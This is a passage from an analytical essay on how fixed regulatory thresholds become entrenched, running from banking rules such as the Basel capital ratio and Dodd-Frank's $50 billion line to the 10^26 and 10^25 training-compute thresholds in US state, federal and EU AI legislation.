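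The $10,000 threshold meets most of the test for entrenchment. Its real value has fallen by more than 85 percent and FinCEN has accepted that too many reports go unread, yet the figure has not changed. There is little evidence that the Treasury considered it provisional, except that Congress left it to a regulation. An ordinary rulemaking could amend that regulation, so legal difficulty does not explain the delay. The agencies that value the reports are part of the government, some of them within the Treasury, while the banks pay for the filing.

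### What indexing did to merger control

The merger threshold avoids this problem because it rises with gross national product. But gross national product grows faster than prices, since it includes real growth as well as inflation. Between 2003, the base year for the adjustment, and 2025, consumer prices rose by about 75 percent and the merger threshold by more than 150 percent. The formula has therefore exempted larger deals in real terms each decade, without anyone having to vote for the change.

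The merger notification threshold jumped to $50 million in 2001. Notifications fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, though a stock market slump accounts for part of the drop. *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), by the economist Thomas Wollmann, tested the effect of the change by comparing newly exempt deals with deals that still needed notification. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply. Officials could still legally challenge these mergers, but they rarely heard of them in time.

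Companies also structure deals to fall just below the notification threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below it. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties room to state a lower price. Indexing the threshold moves this cluster up by a few million dollars a year but does not disperse it.

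### How 8 percent became the capital ratio

The best-known number in banking is a ratio, so inflation does not erode it. A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mainly its shareholders' money and the profits it has kept. If a bank makes $100 of loans with $92 from depositors and $8 of capital, borrowers can default on $8 before the depositors' money is at risk. The Basel Accord of 1988 set a minimum for large international banks of capital equal to 8 percent of their assets, with each asset weighted for risk. At least half of that minimum had to be core capital, mostly shareholders' equity.

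The 8 percent minimum for bank capital came out of a negotiation. In the early 1980s several Latin American governments stopped repaying American banks that had little capital behind their loans. In 1983 Congress told regulators to require more capital, and the banks complained that foreign competitors, above all in Japan, could lend more cheaply because they held less. American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard in January 1987. Other countries then had reason to join because their banks wanted to keep operating in New York and London. In 1988 supervisors from 12 countries, meeting as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, agreed on 8 percent and gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach it. Japanese banks won the right to count part of the paper profit on their shareholdings as capital.

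The accord justifies 8 percent only as a level that should bring about sound and consistent ratios over time, and it contains no estimate of the losses a bank might suffer. The figure did serve the aim of making banks hold more capital. The Committee's own 1999 review found that the average ratio of major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996.

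The risk weights were as rough as the ratio. This is what a bank needed for $100 of each kind of asset:

| Asset | Risk weight | Weighted value | Capital at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond of a developed country's government | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Mortgage security guaranteed by Fannie Mae, a US government-sponsored company | 20% | $20 | $1.60 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $50 | $4 |
| Loan to a company | 100% | $100 | $8 |

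A bank with $100 each in government bonds, home mortgages and company loans had weighted assets of $150 and needed $12 of capital, or 4 percent of the $300 it held in these assets.

### How banks worked around the weights

If each asset earns 60 cents a year after costs, the bank earns 7.5 percent on the $8 of capital behind the company loan and 15 percent on the capital behind the mortgage. Exchanging the mortgage for a Fannie Mae security backed by the same house raises the return on capital to 37.5 percent. The security is safer for the bank because Fannie Mae bears the risk of default, but a bank could profit in the same way from an exchange that hardly changed its risk.

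Company loans offered the most room for this because every company had the same weight. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent, whether the borrower was a secure multinational or a firm close to bankruptcy. Banks therefore had a reason to sell their safest loans to investors, who asked only a small return on them, and to keep the risky ones, which paid more on the same capital. David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described a range of such methods in 2000. In one, a bank packaged loans into securities for sale but kept the portion that would absorb the first losses, so it retained most of the risk while its capital requirement fell. A promise to lend for less than a year had a weight of zero, so banks sold 364-day credit lines.

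The Committee's second accord, in 2004, replaced the flat weights. Banks could use credit ratings, under which a loan to a top-rated company had a weight of 20 percent, or they could calculate the risk with their own models. The accord kept the 8 percent ratio for banks that used models, although a model estimates the capital that a loan needs directly, in dollars. It multiplied that amount by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 0.08, to produce a weighted asset, and 8 percent of the weighted asset equaled the original amount. The Committee also scaled up the models' results by 6 percent to keep the total capital in the banking system about the same as before, so the 1988 level of capital was the benchmark for the newer, better measures of risk.

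In June 2007, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock gained approval to use its own models to calculate risk weights. The risk weight on its home mortgages fell from 50 percent to 15 percent, which cut the capital behind a £100 mortgage from £4 to £1.20. The bank then announced a 30 percent larger dividend. By September, customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The immediate cause was that the bank had financed its lending in money markets that closed that summer, so higher capital might not have saved it. But the revised rule had led its managers to believe that they had capital to spare.

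A third accord, reached in 2010 after the financial crisis, again kept the 8 percent minimum and added other requirements. Ordinary shareholders' equity had to reach 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets instead of 2. A further buffer of 2.5 percent brought the normal total to 10.5 percent. A separate minimum of 3 percent of all assets, with no risk weights, limited what a bank could gain from assets that looked safe. A 2017 revision set a floor on the capital requirements that banks' models could produce. US export officials had similarly left an old chip threshold in place and put a second one above it.

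Regulators have been slowest to change the zero risk weight on government bonds. Governments decide on this rule and also borrow from the banks that follow it. The accords still allow a government to assign a zero weight to its own bonds in its own currency, and European rules extended this to the euro bonds of every member state. Greek bonds had a zero weight until the 2012 restructuring, when private holders gave up more than half of the bonds' face value.

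### The $50 billion line

After the crisis, Congress wanted stricter supervision of banks whose failure could damage the economy. An early House version of the reform let a council of regulators choose these banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used a size threshold instead. A bank holding company (the parent company of one or more banks) with assets of $50 billion or more had to pass yearly stress tests, keep a plan for its orderly closure and meet tougher rules on cash reserves and risk management. The threshold gave regulators less to argue about, and it avoided a published list of firms that investors might take as a promise of rescue. Congress left little record of why it chose $50 billion, and it did not index the amount to inflation.

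The Act let the Federal Reserve raise the $50 billion threshold for some duties, such as closure plans, but not for stress tests, and only if the council of regulators recommended it. The regulators never used this power. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank regulation, suggested $100 billion as a better level. Barney Frank, one of the Act's two namesakes, also came to think that $50 billion had been too low.

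By then banks were adjusting to the Dodd-Frank Act's size limits. In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018), Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found that banks just below the limits of $10 billion and $50 billion grew more slowly after the Act and charged more for loans than other banks. New York Community Bancorp sold loans for several years to stay under $50 billion. A bank that expects to cross a limit has a reason to cross it by a wide margin, since a larger business can more easily bear the extra cost of compliance, and some banks bought competitors to do so.

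Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in May 2018, with votes from both parties. Banks between $50 billion and $100 billion immediately left the stricter regime. For those between $100 billion and $250 billion, the law let the Federal Reserve decide which duties to keep. Its 2019 rule moved most of these banks to a stress test every two years and freed them from the main liquidity requirement, which makes a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If Congress had indexed the original threshold to the size of the economy, it would have been about $68 billion in 2018, so the fivefold increase relaxed the rule as well as updating it.

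### Two readings of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, passed $50 billion in assets in 2017. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise that threshold. The bank's parent company grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the new money into long-term government bonds and guaranteed mortgage securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, these investments lost value. By the end of that year the unrealised loss on the bonds it meant to hold to maturity was about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

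The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, put part of the blame on the looser rules of 2018 and 2019. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023, and that its supervisors would have had to act. The bank would also have faced stress tests before 2024, when its first was due. Barr argued as well that the change had made supervisors more hesitant. Two days after the failure, the government invoked a systemic risk exception to protect every depositor, which supports the review's conclusion, since the looser rules had treated a bank of this size as needing lighter supervision.

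Defenders of the 2018 law, including Barney Frank, who sat on the board of another bank that failed that weekend, denied that the higher threshold had mattered. They had a good argument about the stress tests, because the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenarios assumed a deep recession with low interest rates, in which the bank's bonds would have gained value. Customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning it closed, bringing the two days' requests to about 85 percent of deposits, far more than the 30-day liquidity test assumes. Supervisors had also seen the danger. The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, and no rule had prevented officials from enforcing them.

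The estimated liquidity shortfall is the strongest piece of evidence, and it favours Barr, but it shows only that supervisors would have had another warning, and they were already ignoring others. Neither reading considers the older measure, the capital ratio. The bank's ratio was well above the Basel minimum in its last accounts because its bonds had risk weights of zero or 20 percent. Those weights measure the chance that a borrower will not repay, but not the fall in a bond's price when interest rates rise. The rules also let banks of its size leave unrealised losses out of their capital.

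In July 2023 regulators proposed that all banks above $100 billion count unrealized losses on the bonds they hold for possible sale against their capital. Banks fought the wider package that included this proposal, and the agencies never finished it in that form. New York Community Bancorp, which had once worked to stay under $50 billion, crossed $100 billion in 2023 when it bought part of a failed competitor. In January 2024 it cut its dividend, partly to build up capital for the stricter rules above that line, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Congress has not restored the $50 billion threshold. In January 2026, according to ICBA, the House committee that approved the higher cash-report threshold also voted 33 to 21 to raise several thresholds for community banks.

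## The United States and the 10^26 training threshold

Researchers first suggested a threshold of 10^26 training operations in July 2023, as an example, and wrote down how unsure they were about it. Its origin is therefore easier to trace than that of the $50 billion threshold for stricter bank supervision, since Congress left little record of why it chose that number. In little more than three years, the AI threshold appeared in a presidential order, an export rule, the laws of three states and several federal bills. Most of the early versions included a way to adjust the number, but legislators removed or weakened nearly all of these provisions, and the number stayed the same.

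### An example in an appendix

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety rules for highly capable general-purpose models that might threaten public safety. Its 24 contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. They wanted a definition that a developer could apply before training a model, but nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, and no general-purpose model of the time seemed dangerous. Appendix A therefore discusses several possible definitions without making a "definite recommendation".

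The number 10^26 appears there twice, first as an example of a trigger and then as an example of an exemption. Under the trigger, a regulator would presume that any broad model trained with more computation than that could have dangerous abilities. The exemption would cover every model trained with less. It needs much weaker evidence, because a regulator has to show only that small and academic developers add little to the risk, whereas the trigger presumes that models nobody had yet built could be dangerous. The researchers estimated that computation on that scale cost close to $100 million or more, so anyone who crossed the line could probably afford to comply.

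They also foresaw that better training methods would let developers build dangerous models with less computation than a fixed threshold. One remedy they suggested was a formula that lowers the threshold as newer models score better on standard benchmarks, much as US law adjusts many sums of money for inflation. If developers could match the previous year's scores with half the computation each year, the threshold would fall from 10^26 in 2023 to 5 × 10^25 in 2024 and 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026.

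Another option was to drop the fixed number and cover only models likely to outperform the best ones already shown to be safe. The threshold would then rise automatically as evidence accumulated. But the regulator would have to judge, often from secret information, whether a new model's training methods made it riskier than an old one. The three state laws that later adopted 10^26 include neither option.

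### A placeholder in an executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the order's two definitions of those models. The main definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

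A company could not easily tell whether its model met that description, so the order also included a test. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The test applied only until the Commerce Department could "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" its own technical conditions.

No known public record shows how the White House arrived at 10^26, and the order doesn't explain it. The order came less than four months after Anderljung and colleagues published the same figure, so the White House probably borrowed it. The Institute for Law & AI offers a partial explanation, inferring that officials wanted to cover only models beyond any yet built. The most capable models of 2024 had taken 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer to train, so a run of 10^26 would at least double the record.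 The same reasoning would justify 2 × 10^26 equally well.

No model on the market in 2023 had crossed the 10^26 threshold, according to Maldonado's article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The threshold probably drew less scrutiny as a result, since no company had a product that a slightly higher number would have exempted.

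The Commerce Department never replaced the temporary 10^26 threshold. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that kept the number, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order that set the threshold on 20 January 2025, not quite fifteen months after the order was issued. A week before the revocation, the outgoing administration had used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Rule. The department abandoned that rule in May 2025, which left the federal government enforcing nothing that relied on 10^26.

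By then other drafters were already copying from the order. The order also set a threshold for large computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, uses both numbers. A cluster of that size running at full speed would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

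### California's first attempt

California legislators put the 10^26 threshold into a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. Much like the decay formula, the second test would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as training methods improved, though each developer would have had to work out for itself whether its model qualified.

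Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the comparison with 2024 models, which would have lowered the threshold over time, and added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This condition raises the effective threshold as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, $100 million that bought 10^26 operations in 2024 would buy 4 × 10^26 in 2028, and the bill would not cover models trained that year with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations.

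The cost condition may have raised the effective threshold above 10^26 operations from the start. The Institute for Law & AI's paper assumed that a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million, but Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million for the same year, which would put the effective threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26. The bill used cloud prices, which tend to be higher than the cost of running one's own chips, so the result a developer had to calculate may have been closer to the Institute's figure.

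From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have set a new computation figure by regulation. It could not have changed the $100 million threshold or replaced computation with a different measure. Under the computer export rules, that kind of replacement took 15 years. If the agency had done nothing, 10^26 would have stayed in force.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold.

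### From a power to a report

Legislators replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage with a yearly report, in a round of amendments that narrowed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, they also dropped independent audits planned for 2030, excluded every model below the 10^26 threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The latest amendments had been printed only days before the hearing, and some advocates might not have had time to respond, according to the analysis.

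The same round of changes raised the bill's revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Every developer above 10^26 must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a full plan for managing catastrophic risk and report on the models they use internally.

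The statute describes the companies in this upper group as "well-resourced". Revenue is an odd proxy for that because it measures what a company sells, not what it can spend. A start-up that raises several billion dollars and trains a very large model before it has many customers would escape the heavier duties. The statute also counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation cannot escape them by having little revenue of its own.

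### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act at first used the 10^26 threshold. Unlike California's law, it required that the computation cost at least $100 million, and it covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording.

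New York gave up the provisions that responded to technical change. The cost condition would have exempted more training runs as computation got cheaper, and the distillation clause would have covered capable models far below the threshold. Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same definition as California's.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, draws on conversations with legislative staff and reports that drafters often reuse definitions whole, with little view of the assumptions behind them. The 10^26 threshold came with the assumptions that no existing model had reached it and that reaching it cost about $100 million. The definition that the states share mentions neither.

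### Bills in Congress

The 10^26 threshold has since reappeared in federal proposals. A 2025 Senate bill would make developers submit models above 10^26 operations to Department of Energy tests, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It copies the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test but entirely exempts companies with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also temporarily block state laws on the development of AI models.

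On 23 July the same two members introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 but replaces the $500 million test with two tiers that also count spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and it must hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A start-up with billions in funding but few customers would no longer escape the heavier duties.

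The bill would also let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise any of the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Each threshold would have to be set where it best separates developers who pose a catastrophic risk from those who do not. The Under Secretary would also have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main argument for a lower number. If testing showed that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations was dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

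Limiting the power to one direction would prevent the "regulatory creep" that Anderljung and colleagues warned of, in which officials define dangerous capabilities more and more broadly and overburden developers. But officials could then only loosen the threshold, as presidents did seven times with the computer export threshold, often on thin evidence. The duty to publish reasons is an improvement on that history.

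The table follows the number through its main texts.

| Text | Number | Added conditions | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | 10^26, as an example | None settled | A formula, as one option |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Temporary | Commerce Department, required to update it regularly |
| SB 1047, final version, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Cost above $100 million; lower figures for fine-tuning | A state agency, from 2027 |
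| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (abandoned) | 10^26 | Applied to exports | Commerce Department |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 10^26 | Cost of at least $100 million; distilled models covered | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | Legislature |
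| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | Legislature |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 (draft) | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | Congress, after yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (bill) | 10^26 | Heavier duties by revenue and spending | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |

Some members of Congress have avoided the 10^26 threshold. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 (U.S. Senate 2026) covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, nearly the wording of the main definition in Executive Order 14110. Warner has therefore kept the description that the order's temporary number was supposed to serve, while the states have kept the number. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that a new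 board would develop and periodically reassess the tests that give the description a precise meaning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would leave the thresholds entirely to regulations.

None of these proposals is law. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

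### How many models and companies

The threshold covered no released model in 2023. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025, as the first to cross it. When California passed its law that September, outside estimates put the number at only a few. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with the total almost doubling each year. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is therefore between ten and thirty. Outsiders can only estimate the count because developers rarely publish their training totals.

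The number of companies is smaller and has grown more slowly. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four that the audits in the June draft would reach: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test and have the chips to reach the computation threshold, which some of them may already have crossed. The heavier duties would probably apply to four to eight American companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors still described its reach as a "handful of companies".

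Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover about 200, and that developers of harmless models will pay for risk plans, audits and reports. This cost looks modest under the state laws. Many of the 200 models will come from the same few companies, which must have a risk plan anyway, and in California a smaller developer above the threshold must provide only the short report and notice of serious incidents.

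Maldonado's other objection, that distillation and better training methods produce capable models below the threshold, is stronger. Newer "reasoning" models also use much of their computation to answer each question, and the threshold does not count that computation. A revenue test cannot correct these errors, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the definition regardless of its developer's revenue. The findings in a separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, include a warning that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

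### One wording or several

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. This argument is persuasive for a definition, because identical wording lets one calculation determine whether a model is covered in every state. Developers also have only one set of terms to interpret, and courts can look to rulings from other states for guidance.

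The benefit of a shared threshold is smaller than it sounds. Developers already count their training operations, so checking the total against a second number would take little effort. Any plausible threshold would cover OpenAI and Google, and a difference between states would affect only companies near the line. The states did not harmonise the duties, which cost far more to carry out. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

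Copying an untested figure can make it look better supported than it is. Three legislatures have now adopted 10^26, but the second and third added no evidence that the figure is right, and Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for it. If New York had kept its distillation clause, officials could also have compared the two states after a few years and learned whether such a clause catches dangerous models or merely adds paperwork.

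Uniformity also makes it harder for any one state to correct the threshold later. The FRONTIER Act would go further and bar states from imposing new obligations on the same subjects. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), that clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Uniform wording is a good reason for states to share a number, but it doesn't support choosing 10^26 over another number.

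### California's first review

The Department of Technology's annual report is the only regular review of the threshold that any state has clearly provided for. The Legislature told the department to recommend changes that keep the term "frontier model" applied to models at the frontier of AI development, and also to weigh the law's purposes, which concern catastrophic risk. The first aim favors raising the threshold and the second favors lowering it. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with them from 2023 would now be 6.4 × 10^27. One that fell by half each year to allow for better methods would be 1.25 × 10^25, about 500 times lower.

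The department's instructions also favour measuring training compute. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the factors it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three, while a capability test fails the first. Because the department must follow a compatible federal definition, its review would also tend to lead back to 10^26 if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

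The 10^26 threshold nearly meets the test for entrenchment. Its inventors and the White House both treated it as provisional. The clearest reason for choosing it was that no existing model had reached it. That stopped being true when Grok 3 crossed it, but the text has not changed. The threshold does not yet meet the test because, although California's lawmakers expected it to need review, no official responsible for it has acknowledged that the original reasons no longer hold.

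The first report, due on 1 January 2027, could include that acknowledgement. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for it on 1 June 2026. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, in California's register of agency reports, showed no filing as of 7 August 2026 but already listed a due date for every year to 2039.

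## The European Union and the 10^25 training threshold

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change this threshold without a new law and must do so when necessary, whereas California's officials can only recommend a change to theirs. France and Germany have pressed for an increase since 2025, but the threshold has not changed.

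### A late arrival in the negotiations

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI by its uses, and companies that supplied the underlying models would only have had to cooperate with those who built products on them. OpenAI released ChatGPT days before the member states' governments adopted their negotiating position in December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its position the following June and wanted duties for suppliers of every underlying model.

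Negotiators turned to training compute late in the final talks. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis that predates the final text, they debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25. It is unclear, according to the analysis, how this figure relates to the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind when they used 10^26 as an example.

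Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported on 7 December that the news site Euractiv had seen 10^25 in a compromise text. The parties reached political agreement the next day. Commission officials then told journalists that the figure was initial and meant to catch the frontier models of the time. They also said that lawmakers had not considered whether it covered any existing model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*.

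The EU threshold almost certainly covered GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed for three months, they performed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold was just below the training compute of the strongest existing model, whereas the White House had set its own above that of every existing model six weeks earlier.

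Critics disagreed about whether the threshold was too high or too low. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) wrote the day after the agreement that even models trained with 10^24 operations posed safety and cybersecurity risks too serious for self-regulation. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had planned. He calculated that 10^25 operations cost about $10.4 million in rented chips, including an allowance for failed runs. Many companies had already spent more than that on a single model, and Clark guessed that the French firm Mistral was one of them.

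### How Article 51 works

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. A model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities, and its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

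A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, according to which companies know early because they allocate chips well before training. The Act does not make clear at what point a company planning a training run knows that the model will cross the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They suggest the moment when a company commits its chips to the final run, usually within two weeks of the start. By then the compute estimate is reliable and the company has not yet spent most of the money.

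A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar procedure, which Apple and Microsoft used to contest their obligations for services such as iMessage and Bing. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a large platform that disputes its status has to go to court. The early notice makes a rebuttal difficult, because a provider that has not yet trained its model can only compare its design with those of existing models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend fuller reports after training.

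The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the kinds of data the model handles and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The threshold therefore does not have to cover every dangerous model.

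Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission amend or supplement parts of a law within limits the law sets. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. A new number could therefore take effect within a year of a first draft.

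The duty has no deadline, so the Commission decides for itself when an amendment is necessary. EU lawmakers did set a deadline in a clause added to Article 2 of the AI Act in 2026, which requires delegated acts on certain high-risk products by 2 August 2027. Courts can enforce such deadlines. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had acted unlawfully by missing a deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones.

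### Estimating training compute

A threshold on training compute works only if providers and officials can calculate roughly the same total. Erben and colleagues examine two methods, the first of which is the usual rough formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens. Of the six operations per parameter and token, about two are for reading the token and the other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

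The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula ignores the extra work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. A detailed calculation that includes this work gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent more. The difference is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and used very long ones for about 5 percent of the training.

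The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieve, which is usually 20 to 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that large training runs typically last.

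For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference matters only near the threshold, where one method could put a model at 8 × 10^24 operations and the other at 1.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). They prefer the chip-based method for regulators because it reveals less about a model's design, though it cannot separate the operations that the law counts from others on the same chips.

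### Forecasts and counts

Erben and colleagues also forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 operations in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. They thought it possible that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold by 2026. Across the three dates, their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models, a range too wide to be of much use to an office that has to hire evaluators.

Published counts have stayed near the bottom of the range, but they conflict. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributes a count of 12 "notable" models in April to the research group Epoch AI. A month later, the same site's *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) put Epoch's count above 30. Both reports are second-hand. The higher figure is more believable, because between ten and thirty models had probably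 passed 10^26 by late 2026, and more must have passed 10^25. The true number is probably higher still, because some training totals are unpublished.

On a Q&A page, the European Commission says it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". The threshold no longer does this, because a model just above 10^25 operations now has less than a tenth of the training compute of the largest models.

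### The purpose decides the direction

Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might require amending the threshold, "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper computation is a reason to raise it, but the Article gives no method for weighing one against the other.

The answer depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. If it should single out the most advanced models, it has to rise as fast as the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At 4.5-fold growth, keeping the 2023 position for three years gives

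10^25 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9.1 × 10^26

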